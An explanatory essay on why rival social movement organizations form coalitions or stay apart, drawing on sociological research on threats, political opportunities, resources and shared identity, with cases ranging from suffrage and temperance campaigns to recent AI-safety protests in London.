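# When Rival Movement Organizations Form Coalitions

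## What a coalition is and why rivals hesitate to join one

Most social movements contain many organizations that want roughly the same thing and draw on the same supporters. Sometimes these organizations act together, in what sociologists call a coalition, and sometimes they stay apart even when joining forces seems the obvious choice. Sociologists have studied both outcomes for decades in the labor, peace, women's and environmental movements, among others. Campaigns about artificial intelligence (AI) now provide new cases.

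On February 28, 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI and Pull the Plug organized the march with other grassroots groups. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI, chiefly because it fears human extinction. Pull the Plug, founded in late 2025 by two people, one of whom also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, campaigns on harms people already feel. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's report on the march, *Scream if you want to move slower!*, noted that critics of AI often fall into one of these two camps, safety or ethics. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter's review of its own work, calls the two interests "historically opposed" and counts the march as a success of coalition building, with both groups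 present in equal numbers.

Each organizer still described the event in its own way. PauseAI's registration page advertised a first coalition march of AI activist groups, then set out PauseAI's own demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause on condition that all their competitors pause too. Pull the Plug's *March Against The Machines* invited people to the same march by citing lost creativity, security and connection. Afterwards PauseAI (2026) issued a press release that credited only PauseAI in the headline, although the text named Pull the Plug. Both invitations had called the event the March Against the Machines, but the British chapter's review lists it as the March for AI Safety.

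### The basic terms

A movement organization is a formal or informal group that pursues a social movement's goals, such as a campaign group or an advocacy nonprofit. *Social Movement Industries* (Zald and McCarthy, 1979) used a narrower definition that covered only formal organizations, with membership lists and written rules. The broader definition suits protest groups better because many have neither.

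A coalition consists of two or more organizations that pool effort or resources for a shared goal while each keeps its own structure. Organizations that merge give up their separate structures. In *Rethinking Coalitions*, the sociologist Whittier describes two weaker relationships among like-minded groups, neither of which involves pooling. In "spillover", groups influence each other without acting together. "Niche competitors" are rival organizations within the same movement.

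Coalitions also differ in how long they last. An event coalition forms for a single action, such as one protest or one joint letter. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, studied this type in the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. An enduring coalition works together over many actions, usually with a name, staff or rules. An event coalition organized the London march, and by late autumn its two main organizers were holding separate events. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on November 21 and that Pull the Plug marched with Extinction Rebellion on December 5. Separate events don't necessarily mean the groups quarreled, because an event coalition doesn't commit its members to anything after the event.

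Coalitions also differ in whether their partners belong to the same movement. A within-movement coalition joins groups from one movement, whose causes and goals already roughly match. A cross-movement coalition joins groups from different movements, which share a goal but come to it from different causes. *Alliance Building across Social Movements* (Beamish and Luebbers 2009) argues that cross-movement coalitions are harder to hold together, because partners must explain and defend assumptions that nobody questions within their own movement. Classifying a coalition is partly a matter of judgment. Someone who sees a single movement against unregulated AI will call the London march a within-movement coalition, but the organizers' own talk of opposed interests suggests a cross-movement one.

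### What rivals compete for

Zald and McCarthy observe that organizations with similar goals "ought" to cooperate, but their similarity makes them rivals. They appeal to the same sympathizers, who have limited money and time.

Money is the plainest example. The Legal Defense Fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, separated from its parent in 1957 under pressure from the tax authorities, so that donors could keep deducting their gifts. Few donors noticed, and for the next 22 years many people took the two for one group. Checks meant for one often went to the other. The NAACP eventually moved to stop the Fund from using its initials in fundraising. The two organizations had no great disagreement about civil rights, but they fought over the name because it brought in donations.

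Zald and McCarthy hypothesized, but did not test, that competition for members depends on how much groups ask of them. They expected it to be mild among groups that ask little, since one person can belong to several, and fierce among groups that ask for heavy commitment and treat every person who joins another group as a loss. Groups also compete for what they call symbolic dominance, the reputation for having the best program, tactics and leaders. Press attention and credit for victories build that reputation, which attracts donors and recruits. PauseAI UK's review, for example, lists name recognition and a high ranking in web searches among the group's "crucial assets", because people who become worried about AI then find PauseAI first.

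Rival organizations can cope with competition by specializing. *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, a statistical study of American peace, women's and environmental organizations, found that stronger competition led protest groups to narrow both their goals and their tactics. If one group litigates, another lobbies and a third marches, a committed supporter has a reason to give to all three. Specialized groups can gain from a coalition because each has something the others lack, but they may hesitate to join because each also has a distinct profile to protect.

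### What joining costs and what it offers

The most immediate drawback of joining a coalition is the time it takes. Someone has to attend meetings, negotiate wording and answer partners' messages, and a small group takes those hours from its own campaigns. PauseAI UK, for example, runs on about £100,000 a year and had no funding secured past June 2026 when it wrote its review.

A joint action also makes a group less distinct to the public. WORC's *Build Your Own Organization First*, a guide for community organizers, warns that doing everything in the coalition's name often leaves the biggest contributors feeling they get too little credit. They also lose some control over message and tactics. These are serious losses for a group that depends on public recognition, and they help explain the competing labels for the London march.

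Joining a coalition can also mean compromising on demands, even those at the core of what a group stands for. The Ogoni people of the Niger Delta wanted indigenous rights and autonomy above all, but they played that goal down and stressed pollution and economic exploitation to win the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) takes this case, in which the weaker partner did most of the adjusting, from the political scientist Clifford Bob. Equal partners can also disagree over demands. Inside Higher Ed describes how two rival American coalitions against the Iraq War differed over the agenda of a protest. United for Peace and Justice wanted to focus on ending the war, as the one point on which most groups could agree, while ANSWER preferred to take on other injustices as well. They worked together at various points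 between 2003 and 2005, and then stopped. PauseAI UK reports in its review that there are strong short-term incentives to water down its demands, and it treats the word "pause" in its name as a safeguard against doing so.

Finally, partners' conduct and opinions affect a group's own reputation. During the 1991 Gulf War, American peace activists held two rival marches because one organizing group refused to condemn Iraq's invasion of Kuwait or to support sanctions as an alternative to war. A decade later, according to The Nation's *A Hundred Peace Movements Bloom*, the press was emphasizing the ties between new antiwar coalitions and small communist parties. Groups that marched with these coalitions risked being blamed for views they had never shared.

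Despite these drawbacks, coalitions offer considerable benefits, the first of which is higher turnout. The joint march drew some 300 people, while PauseAI's London protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen, by Transformer's account. Public worry about AI was also growing, so the partnership does not explain all of the increase. Broad alliances also seem to help campaigns win. Van Dyke and Amos cite a comparison of five Latin American countries in which campaigns against free-market reforms did better where activists had built broad coalitions. This evidence is only suggestive, since campaigns that are already likely to succeed may attract more partners, and Van Dyke and Amos themselves call the research on coalition success limited.

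Partners also bring skills and contacts. In Los Angeles, Korean immigrants and African Americans worked together partly because the Korean immigrants had more money and the African Americans had long experience of organizing and more ties to other organizations. Contacts can spread an action widely. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 18 partners for its American protest of October 20, 2026, including a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Women's March. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, although only about two dozen people turned up at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Partners also give each other added credibility, according to Whittier. Officials find it harder to dismiss a demand as one faction's concern when a nurses' union and a climate group both make it.

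If a campaign wins, everyone who shares the cause benefits, including groups that stayed out of the coalition. But only the groups that joined bear the lost staff time, the blurred profile and the embarrassing partner. Members do, however, gain contacts and skills that other groups don't. A group can therefore have good reasons to hesitate even when everyone agrees that the cause would gain. Rivals can still cooperate, though. *Competition and Cooperation*, a study of organizations in general, points out that the similarities that make organizations compete also give them opportunities to cooperate, so similarity alone does not predict which they will do.

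### What might tip the balance

Explanations of why groups join in some circumstances and hold back in others rely on a handful of terms.

A political threat is a development that will harm a group's goals or constituents if the group does not act, such as proposed cuts to public funding of abortions for American abortion-rights groups. A political opportunity is a change in politics that raises a group's chance of winning if it acts, such as a state legislature's new willingness to relax its abortion law. The idea comes from a large body of research on how the political setting shapes protest, which Meyer (2004) reviews in *Protest and Political Opportunities*.

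Ideological distance is how far two groups' beliefs about the problem, its causes and the right remedy differ. Collective identity is a group's shared sense of who "we" are and who is an outsider. People may agree on a remedy and still feel that the others are outsiders. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the form for its December march, listed climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs for supporters to choose from, but a supporter whose main concern was human extinction had to tick "other".

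A broker, or bridge builder, is a person or organization with ties to groups that otherwise have little contact. Without one, a coalition may never form. When day care workers went on strike in Berlin, feminist organizations never joined them. Van Dyke and Amos report that nobody inside those organizations had the connections to make the strikers' case.

Van Dyke and Amos group the research on how coalitions form by five factors. Each factor supports one or more of the explanations scholars have proposed.

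| Factor | What Van Dyke and Amos report | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Social ties | Past joint work and people with ties to several groups make a coalition much more likely | Personal ties and brokers |
| Organizational structure | Groups with several issues, a division of labor and professional leaders join more readily | Partly ties, partly costs and benefits |
| Ideology, culture and identity | Compatible beliefs help, and differences can keep apart groups that share a goal | Shared beliefs and identity |
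| Institutional environment | Threats and opportunities both prompt coalitions, and the layout of government affects which groups work together | Threats and openings |
| Resources | Groups join to gain what they lack, but need money and time to spare for it | Resources, and costs and benefits |

Organizational structure has no separate explanation because it works through the others. A group that campaigns on several issues tends to contain people who have worked in several movements and can act as brokers. A group with a clear division of labor can send one person to the coalition's meetings while the rest carry on, so joining takes up less of its members' time. The remaining rows overlap too. The sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg has suggested that a threat makes supporters more willing to donate, which eases the competition for money. Part of the apparent effect of threats may therefore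 come from increased donations. Van Dyke and Amos concede that sociologists have not fully worked out the costs and benefits, and refer readers to political scientists who study lobbying groups.

### Three kinds of evidence

Most of what scholars know about coalitions comes from case studies, in which a researcher follows one coalition through interviews, documents and meetings to reconstruct who joined, in what order and why. Beamish and Luebbers did this for an alliance of environmental justice and peace groups that opposed a high-security disease laboratory in Boston, and traced how the members eased tensions over race, class and neighborhood. Case studies are better at showing how something happened than whether it would happen elsewhere, especially when the researcher picks a coalition because it succeeded. Levi and Murphy guarded against this in Seattle by including attempts that failed,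 which allowed them to find that common interests and a common way of presenting the issue were necessary for a coalition but not sufficient.

Event-history statistics use a long record of many groups or places. For each year, the researcher notes which groups had yet to join a coalition, which of them then joined, and what conditions they faced. Suppose 5 out of 100 unattached groups join in a quiet year, and 10 out of 100 join in a year with a hostile new law. The rate of joining has doubled, and the researcher can use a statistical model to check whether it still doubles after allowing for differences in, say, the groups' budgets. The method includes groups that never join, which case studies tend to leave out. However, researchers can only test the effects of conditions that someone has recorded, and newspapers and archives record laws and budgets far better than friendship or trust.

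Systematic comparison of cases falls between these two. The researcher takes perhaps a few dozen case studies, records whether certain conditions were present in each (a threat, compatible beliefs, ample money, prior ties), and looks for the combinations that occur with a coalition. A condition is necessary if no coalition formed without it, and sufficient if a coalition formed every time it was present. Holly McCammon and Nella Van Dyke compared published studies in this way. The technique can show that two conditions matter only in combination, or that different combinations can lead to a coalition. But it reduces matters of degree to a yes or a no, and its results reflect any bias in the cases, since researchers are less likely to have written about a coalition that never formed.

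## The case that threats and openings bring groups together

One explanation is that rival groups cooperate mainly because their circumstances change. Groups that have kept apart for years join forces when a hostile president takes office, a government announces cuts, or a legislature that used to ignore them becomes willing to listen. On this view, the drawbacks of joining a coalition stay much the same from year to year, while the drawbacks of staying out can change suddenly.

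The speed with which some coalitions form is good evidence that threats and openings bring groups together. On November 9, 2016, the day after Americans elected Donald Trump, student groups at the University of California's Merced campus protested together. Van Dyke and Amos recount that an LGBT group, the Black Student Union, a Chicano student organization and a group for undocumented students took part, and that even the Bakery Club mobilized its members. Many students feared that they or their families would face harassment or deportation. Beliefs, budgets and friendships change slowly, so they cannot easily explain why these groups protested together that day and not a week earlier.

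In the fall of 2025, the Trump administration pressed nine universities to sign a compact that offered access to federal benefits in exchange for support for the president's priorities. An organizer told Waging Nonviolence (2025) that students from eight of the nine were on a call within 24 hours to discuss a response. Students at Brown, one of the nine, held their own two-hour call and decided to found an organization, Brown Rise Up.

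### How an outside event changes the decision

A threat makes acting alone riskier. In an ordinary year, a small group that campaigns by itself risks only a lack of progress. Once a hostile bill is scheduled for a vote, the group could lose what it already has, and it may know that its own letters and marches won't stop the bill. A vote three weeks away also sets a deadline for partnership talks that groups could otherwise put off indefinitely.

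A threat also gives groups a common opponent, which they can agree to resist even when their goals differ. Van Dyke and Amos cite research on South Korea, where government repression of protest pushed groups in the pro-democracy movement into alliances. They also cite a study of American labor disputes in which threats from employers brought unions more allies, including churches and civic groups, and led those allies to give more money and food.

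An opening, by contrast, raises the reward for acting together. A joint campaign is wasted effort if the legislature has no intention of passing a reform, but partners' added influence might win the last few votes for one that is close to passing.

In principle, a threat and an opening can give groups equal reason to campaign together. Suppose a bill would cost a group's supporters $10 million, and a joint campaign would cut its chance of passing from 60 to 40 percent. The campaign is worth $2 million to them. If another bill would bring the same people $10 million, a joint campaign that raised its chance of passing from 40 to 60 percent would also be worth $2 million. If groups decided by expected financial benefit alone, threats and openings of equal size would produce equal numbers of coalitions.

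Threats may produce more coalitions than openings do, partly because people generally mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Partners in a defensive campaign also have less to negotiate, because they only need to agree that things should stay as they are. Partners who want to use an opening must agree on what to ask for, and each may hope to take the credit for a new law, so an opening can worsen the rivalry that keeps groups apart.

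### Sixty years of campus protest

Van Dyke (2003), in *Crossing movement boundaries*, examined what led American college students to protest in coalition between 1930 and 1990, a period that included friendly and hostile governments as well as lean and prosperous years. The study distinguishes coalitions within one movement from those between movements.

Local threats made within-movement coalitions more likely, while threats to many constituencies at once made cross-movement coalitions more likely. This makes sense if groups respond mainly to what endangers their own members. If a college decides to close its women's center, the women's groups on campus have a reason to unite, but the antiwar group has little reason to join them. A president who is hostile to the left in general gives all of them a reason. Van Dyke and Amos cite the study as evidence that antagonists such as governors and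 presidents provoke collaboration. The Merced protest fits this pattern, since each group there had its own grounds for fearing the new president.

Money had a narrower effect. When resources were more plentiful, coalitions within movements were more common, but coalitions between movements were not. One plausible reason is that groups in the same movement depend on the same donors, so more money eases their rivalry, whereas groups in different movements compete less to begin with.

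Van Dyke also found that both types of coalition were more likely when organizations that worked on several issues were present. One of these, Students for a Democratic Society, a leading group of the 1960s New Left, helped assemble broad coalitions. This result counts against explaining coalitions by external conditions alone, because even when a threat gives many constituencies a reason to act, somebody still has to bring them together.

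The study covers an unusually long period, but its results may not carry over from student clubs to professional advocacy groups. A joint rally takes a student club an afternoon, and its leaders' grudges leave with them when they graduate within a few years. An organization that pays salaries has more to lose by sharing its name. Joint protests are also event coalitions, so the findings concern what gets groups to act together once and offer little evidence about what would keep them together.

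### Whether threats matter more than openings

Published studies more often credit threats than opportunities with producing coalitions. Van Dyke and Amos list 11 studies in which threats led to coalitions, three in which opportunities did, and ten in which a combination of the two did. The individual cases are more informative than this count, which is only a rough guide because scholars may be drawn to dramatic threats and the coalitions that follow them.

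*Political opportunities and collective identity in Ohio's gay and lesbian movement* (Van Dyke and Cress 2006) follows the movement from 1970 to 2000. Gay men and lesbians had often organized separately, and some lesbians had founded separatist groups. According to Van Dyke and Amos, the AIDS epidemic and the rise of the Christian Right led the two to collaborate more than they ever had before. AIDS killed far more gay men than lesbians, while the Christian Right opposed the rights of both. Because the two threats overlapped in time, it is hard to tell from this case whether a shared danger was necessary or whether a danger to one partner would have been enough.

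Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001 and its government fell. According to Van Dyke and Amos, Elizabeth Borland found that the crisis inspired some women's groups in Buenos Aires, but not others, to overcome differences of ideology and identity. An earlier study helps explain which groups were open to partners. In *Social movement organizations and coalitions* (2008), Borland compared women's organizations in the city and found several routes to cooperation. Some cooperating groups engaged in confrontational protest, others had broad goals and involved nonmembers, and still others were inclusive and had a formal division of labor. Every group in the city lived through the same crisis, so differences in their responses must have come from the groups or from the ties between them.

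Borland and Sutton drew on 105 interviews, collected between 2002 and 2020, with abortion rights advocates, feminists and other activist women in Argentina. They trace several features of the national campaign for legal abortion, which began in 2005 and eventually won, to collective action during the 2001 crisis. A threat can therefore contribute to a coalition that forms years later and pursues a different goal.

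The American movement against the Iraq War comes closest to separating the effects of threats and openings, because wars tend to bring the two at different times. Rojas (2026) explains in *How anti-war movements rise, fade, and endure* that the public usually rallies behind a war at the start and tires of it later. The danger activists want to prevent is therefore greatest when they are least likely to be heard, and Rojas calls protest in a war's early days almost futile. If openings drove cooperation, antiwar groups should have waited, but huge protests took place around the world in February 2003, a month before the invasion. In the United States, United for Peace and Justice brought religious groups and labor unions together in one coalition.

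Ellen Reese, Christine Petit and David Meyer attribute the movement's sudden rise to both the threat of war and the activists who crossed over from other movements. Personal ties also help explain which organizations joined Win Without War, another coalition of the period. The threat therefore explains when coalitions formed better than it explains which organizations joined them.

The antiwar movement's later decline points to the same conclusion, since the movement lost support as its political opening grew and the threat seemed to shrink. *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (Heaney and Rojas 2011) studied the decline from 2007 to 2009 using 5,398 surveys of demonstrators, along with interviews and observation. Democrats were gaining power in Washington, which should have given the movement better access. But Democratic protesters, many of whom had joined out of hostility to Republicans,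 withdrew while American troops were still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Northern Ireland in the 1960s is the main case of an opening bringing groups together. Unionists, who were mostly Protestant, controlled the state's institutions and favored their own community. A civil rights movement demanded changes to housing, elections and policing for the largely Catholic nationalist minority, but set aside the divisive question of whether Northern Ireland should remain part of the United Kingdom. Its partners included republicans, who wanted a united Ireland and some of whom had recently fought for one. Maney (2007), in *From Civil War to Civil Rights and Back Again*, argues that the defeat of an earlier guerrilla campaign by the Irish Republican Army (IRA) helped to liberalize the state's policies. Republicans who remained active became open to other strategies, and their organizations became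 an integral part of the nonviolent movement.

Widespread protest in many countries in the late 1960s created a further opening. Van Dyke and Amos report that it helped the Northern Irish campaigners find foreign partners. But Maney (2000), who examined the international network from 1967 to 1972, shows that the network brought together organizations that held opposite positions on issues in their own countries. Competition for resources led to rival blocs, and outside allies amplified existing disputes in Northern Ireland. Loyalists reacted violently to the reforms, and concessions and repression together helped revive armed republicanism.

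The opening helped the partners form a coalition but did little to sustain it. Maney notes that coalitions tend to decline once an exceptional opportunity or a threat has passed. For example, a network that sought voting rights for Dominicans living abroad waned after a Dominican party lost the presidency in 1986, and did not revive until the 1990s.

Evidence from Latin America suggests that some coalitions need both a threat and an opening. *Social Movement Partyism* (Almeida 2010) examines alliances between protest movements and opposition parties in five countries. Almeida treats democratization as the opening because it brought legal recognition, less repression and potential allies inside the state. The threat was a series of free-market reforms after the debt crisis of the early 1980s, including subsidy cuts, layoffs and the sale of public companies. The first round set off a wave of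 protest, but few countries had yet held several competitive elections, and parties and movements had had little chance to form lasting relationships. When governments began a second round in the 1990s, democracy was better established, and opposition parties often joined the protests.

In Ecuador, for instance, indigenous organizations, public-sector unions and student groups formed a coalition in 1995 to defeat a referendum on privatization. More than 60 percent of voters sided with them. Activists from the campaign later founded a party, Pachakutik, which helped stop a trade agreement with the United States in 2006. Indigenous groups and the secular left united against a common threat, and elections gave them a way to win and a reason to stay organized.

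These partners had less cause for rivalry than two campaign groups with the same donors, because a party seeking votes and a movement seeking a policy can each gain without taking much from the other. The pattern is also far from universal. Almeida reports on 281 protest campaigns against austerity in Latin America between 1995 and 2001, all of them under democracy. Over 40 percent involved at least two distinct challengers, and the rest involved only one.

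The cases suggest that threats trigger coalitions more often than openings do, especially between unlike groups. Openings seem to matter more for what a coalition can do once its members have a reason to form it. Coalitions can also form without openings, as the South Korean alliances did under repression.

### One event, two labels

Scholars usually classify an event as a threat or an opportunity after they know what followed, and many events could be classified as either. Argentina's crisis endangered people's livelihoods, but it also discredited the politicians in charge. Scholars of the labor coalitions against the North American Free Trade Agreement describe such agreements both as threats that unite workers across borders and as arenas where workers can present grievances. The liberalization in Northern Ireland was an opening for civil rights campaigners, but for republicans it followed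 a military defeat. Staggenborg's study of American abortion-rights groups suggests that even a hostile government can help groups raise money.

The theory is hard to refute because a scholar can credit threat when a coalition forms in bad times and opportunity when one forms in good times. Almost every year brings a movement both good and bad news, so one of the two explanations is almost always available.

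The problem also affects statistical work. In *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, Meyer and Minkoff (2004) analyzed data on the American civil rights movement using different definitions of political opportunity. The results depended on how broadly they defined opportunity and on which outcome they were explaining (protest, the founding of organizations or policy), so two careful researchers could reach different conclusions about the same movement.

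Part of the disagreement is over whether threats and opportunities consist only of structural factors or also of people's perceptions, a question Goldstone (2004) raises about opportunity. The antiwar surveys suggest that perceptions matter a great deal, since many Democrats stopped marching even though the wars went on. But if the only evidence that people felt threatened is that they formed a coalition, the explanation is circular again.

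### Threats that produced no coalition

On February 28, 2026, the United States went to war with Iran. Rojas reports that 41 percent of Americans supported the war when it began and 36 percent by May. Jacobin's *Why Is There No Antiwar Movement in the US?* (2026) cites a poll that put initial support even lower, at 38 percent, and calls the war the most unpopular in American history at its start. The war also raised costs for people who had no principled objection to war. Oil rose from about $60 a barrel in February to more than $100 in the days after the war started, and food and gasoline prices also rose.

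Van Dyke's campus findings suggest that a broad coalition would form against the Iran war, since the war hurt many constituencies. Public opinion also provided an opening, and the Iraq-era protests were a precedent. Waging Nonviolence (2026) credits those protests with a critical role in discrediting "forever wars" across the political spectrum. Yet Rojas describes the protest against the Iran war as muted.

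Rojas's explanation is that people hesitate to criticize even unpopular wars. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the Iraq war, which was more popular at the outset, met with mass protest. Jacobin offers seven hypotheses and concedes the question isn't easy. Whatever the reason, a serious threat and a receptive public were not enough.

El Salvador provides a comparison within one country. Between 1995 and 1997 its government privatized telecommunications, pensions and electricity distribution. Unions protested without success. According to Almeida, they failed to form a strong enough bond with the main left-wing party, the FMLN, a former guerrilla army that was busy learning to compete in elections. When the government tried to privatize part of the public health system from 1999 to 2003, the party joined the unions. Its legislators walked in marches of 15,000 to 200,000 people and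 introduced a bill that the health unions had helped to write. The government suspended its plans.

Both periods came after the civil war and involved the same kind of threat, so the threat alone can't explain the difference. By 1997, the FMLN had won many more seats, and it wanted allies in the streets to help it keep those seats. Voters had seen prices rise after the earlier sales. Polls found 55 percent of the public opposed to health privatization in 1997 and 87 percent in early 2003. Both health campaigns also began in the months before an election. These changes all made an alliance more attractive to the party, but because they happened together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

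In the Niger Delta, other peoples had grievances like those of the Ogoni but failed to win the same foreign partners. Van Dyke and Amos, drawing on Clifford Bob, attribute this largely to a lack of skilled leadership. They also cite research on American labor and environmental groups, which often care about the same issue but collaborate less than one might expect. The government handles labor and environmental protection in separate policy arenas, so the two kinds of group deal with different officials.

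Threats may still help coalitions form, even if most threats don't lead to one. But the failures weaken the stronger claim that outside events largely explain why coalitions form and that the groups themselves matter little.

### How to tell the two apart

In a fair test, researchers would label events as threats or opportunities before looking at the results. They could start with Almeida's definitions, in which a threat means losing benefits that a group already has and an opportunity means gaining new ones. They could apply these definitions to each group separately, since the same event may threaten one and help another. Suffragists and temperance campaigners in the United States, for example, both wanted to change the law, but a setback for one was not necessarily a setback for the other.

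The researcher should also record threats and openings separately, so that a year can have either, both or neither. Van Dyke and Goldstone (2010), in *Protest Cycles and Party Politics*, consider both elite allies and elite antagonists in American student protest from 1930 to 1990, and the same approach would work for coalitions. If threats matter by themselves, groups should cooperate more often in years with only a threat than in years with neither. If threats matter only when groups also have some hope of success, cooperation should increase only in years with both.

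Researchers also need to measure the size of a threat or opening. Almeida cites a study of more than fifty developing countries that counted the agreements each government had negotiated with the International Monetary Fund and found that resistance was more widespread where there had been more agreements. Such a count does not depend on what protesters did afterward. Perceptions are harder to measure, but researchers could regularly survey members of many organizations about what they expect to lose or gain. Surveys at demonstrations are less suitable because they leave out people who stayed at home.

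Researchers would also have to distinguish a greater willingness to cooperate from an overall increase in protest. Suppose groups hold 100 protests in a quiet year, 20 of them joint, and 200 in a year with a serious threat, 40 of them joint. The number of joint protests has doubled, but their share is still 20 percent, so the groups are no more inclined to cooperate than before. Only a rise in that share would show that the threat had made groups more willing to work together.

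The compact of 2025 would make a good test, because the administration initially sent it to only nine universities. Researchers could compare joint student action at those nine with that at similar universities that had not received it, before and after the announcement. They would need to know who was already working together. PEN America's *Conversations on the Quad* reports that student organizers had decided the previous summer that they needed a unified response to attacks on their rights, and that when the compact came out, their coalition, Students Rise Up, was planning protests for May 2026. The organizer who described the 24-hour call was the managing director of one of the coalition's member organizations.

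## The case that shared beliefs and identity set the limits

Threats and openings usually affect many groups at once, yet only some of those groups join forces. Another explanation is that groups cooperate only when their beliefs and identities are close enough. On this view, groups whose ideologies differ too much stay apart, however much a coalition would help them.

On this view, shared beliefs and identity limit which groups can form a coalition. Money, friendships or a hostile president may decide whether groups within that limit act together, but they cannot bring in a group from outside it. The view is consistent with the fact that rivals who agree on nearly everything often compete.

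Differences in belief and identity are likely to limit coalitions because partners have to decide together what to demand, who will speak for them, which tactics to rule out and what compromise to accept. Groups with similar beliefs can settle most of this quickly because they would have made much the same choices alone. Other groups have to bargain over each point, and leaders who concede too much may lose members who joined because of the group's beliefs. Bargaining may not overcome differences in collective identity, because members may object to the partner itself, whatever the terms.

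Whittier reports that in McCammon and Van Dyke's comparison of published case studies, no coalition formed without either compatible ideologies or a threat to the groups' goals. Most of the coalitions grew out of compatible beliefs, and even a threat did not unite groups whose beliefs differed substantially. Other studies have found that fairly small differences cause trouble, such as those between liberal and radical feminists or between immigrant and welfare rights groups. Gawerc (2020), in *Diverse social movement coalitions*, calls coalitions of unlike partners exceptionally challenging to build.

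Some of the agreement among partners may result from cooperation, though, rather than cause it. Van Dyke and Amos cite Brian Obach's study of a coalition of labor and environmental organizations, whose members came to support each other on issues where they had previously taken no position. A researcher who compared their beliefs only after several years of working together would overestimate how much they had agreed at the start.

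### Different goals and different diagnoses

Groups with opposite goals, such as supporters and opponents of gay rights, have no reason to campaign together on that issue. More often, potential partners share many goals but rank them differently. Sapiro (2020), in *Power and Fragility of Social Movement Coalitions*, argues that disagreement over priorities is crucial when resources are tight.

Anna Howard Shaw campaigned for women's right to vote and for temperance, the movement against alcohol. She eventually led the suffrage department of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), the largest women's temperance organization. The Library of Congress (2023) quotes an 1888 letter in which Shaw recalled being asked at a lecture whether woman suffrage was more important than prohibition and answering, "yes, a hundred times more." Someone with that view can work with temperance campaigners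 for years, but will part from them if a legislature offers one reform at the expense of the other.

Groups can also want the same outcome but disagree about what causes the problem. Their diagnosis affects whom they blame, which remedy they favor and how they present the issue to the public. Van Dyke and Amos mention a formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands that had trouble mobilizing people because its members fought over strategy and how to present their cause. These disagreements do less damage when different diagnoses lead to the same remedy, since partners can then support the same bill for different reasons.

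Even groups that share a goal may disagree over how to reach it. *The Connection Between the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Prohibition Party* examines two organizations that wanted to ban alcohol, using presidential elections from 1876 to 1900. They formed an alliance in 1882, and the WCTU's strength helped the party gain voters in the 1884 election. But they slowly diverged over how to achieve prohibition, and there is little evidence of a significant connection between them after that election.

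### Who may act for whom

Some groups agree on what the problem is and on their goals but hold ideas about activism that rule out a coalition. In the 1960s and 1970s, Black, Chicana (Mexican American) and white women in the United States built separate feminist movements. Roth points out in *Organizing One's Own* (2012) that feminists of different races still met and exchanged ideas, and that Black women were among the leaders of the National Organization for Women (NOW). Chicana feminists sympathized with much of the white feminists' agenda, though not with white feminists themselves.

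Many activists of the time, however, believed that people should organize their own communities and that nobody should act on another group's behalf. Van Dyke and Amos, summarizing Roth's research, report that this belief kept many women's organizations from forming coalitions across racial and ethnic lines in the early 1970s. Roth's dissertation, *On their own and for their own* (1998), calls the outcome a "consensual separation". The groups shared this belief, so simply counting shared beliefs would have predicted more cooperation than took place.

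Roth also gives other causes. Black and Chicana women were worse off than white women, which reduced the potential for joint organizing from the start. They were also loyal to the civil rights and nationalist movements, where some men dismissed feminism as a step backward. According to Binghamton University's summary of Roth's book, some women tried to bring feminism into their own ethnic movements, a burden that white women did not face. Existing movements were competing with one another and relied on women for their daily work, so a new feminist organization threatened to take away people they needed. With so many causes, it is impossible to tell how many coalitions would have formed if activists had felt free to organize across racial lines.

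According to Van Dyke and Amos, an environmental group that Paul Lichterman studied in the 1990s shared a coalition's goals and had multicultural values, but would not join because its members saw activism as an individual project and not a community one. A coalition asks an organization to commit as a body, which people who regard activism as a matter of personal conscience may find strange or even objectionable.

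Beliefs about how to run an organization can also limit coalitions. Gretchen Arnold's research on feminist coalitions suggests that groups with no hierarchy, in which all members share in decisions, may find coalition work difficult. A coalition usually needs delegates who can make commitments between meetings, and these groups may not want to give anyone that power.

Rewording a joint demand does little to overcome such obstacles, but groups can change how they behave. The Raging Grannies, a rowdy movement of older women in Canada, wanted to work with indigenous environmental activists. Van Dyke and Amos recount that the Grannies moderated their tactics, dressed more conventionally, lent resources to indigenous protests and made room for indigenous activists at their own gatherings.

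### How suffragists and temperance campaigners drew closer

Holly McCammon and Karen Campbell's *Allies on the Road to Victory* (2002) examines how suffragists and the WCTU formed a coalition after their ideologies had moved closer together. It uses event-history analysis to study when the two began to cooperate in the American states.

Van Dyke and Amos report that suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) did not work in coalition at first because they had conflicting ideas about the roles of men and women. The suffragists then began to stress the differences between the sexes and to argue that women had special knowledge that would be valuable in politics. This gave them more common ground with WCTU activists, and the two movements began to form coalitions. Van Dyke and Amos also list the study of this case among those in which threats encouraged cooperation, so the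 change of argument is only part of the explanation.

Under the new argument, temperance women could keep their belief that women had a distinct role and use it as a reason to vote. If women knew most about homes and children, lawmakers needed their judgment on both. Frances Willard, the WCTU's president, made a similar case under the name "home protection". Suffrage 2020 Illinois' *Temperance and Suffrage* (2019) explains that many women unpersuaded by claims of fairness or justice would support suffrage if they thought it would protect their families.

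The change took years. In 1889 the president of the Illinois WCTU remarked that "the old doctrine of Woman's Rights" had become more palatable. Suffrage 2020 Illinois' *The Illinois WCTU and Suffrage* (2020) reports that legislative defeats also strengthened the organization's commitment to suffrage. By the turn of the century that commitment was firm, and the WCTU's newspaper often publicized suffrage events, but suffrage never became the organization's main aim.

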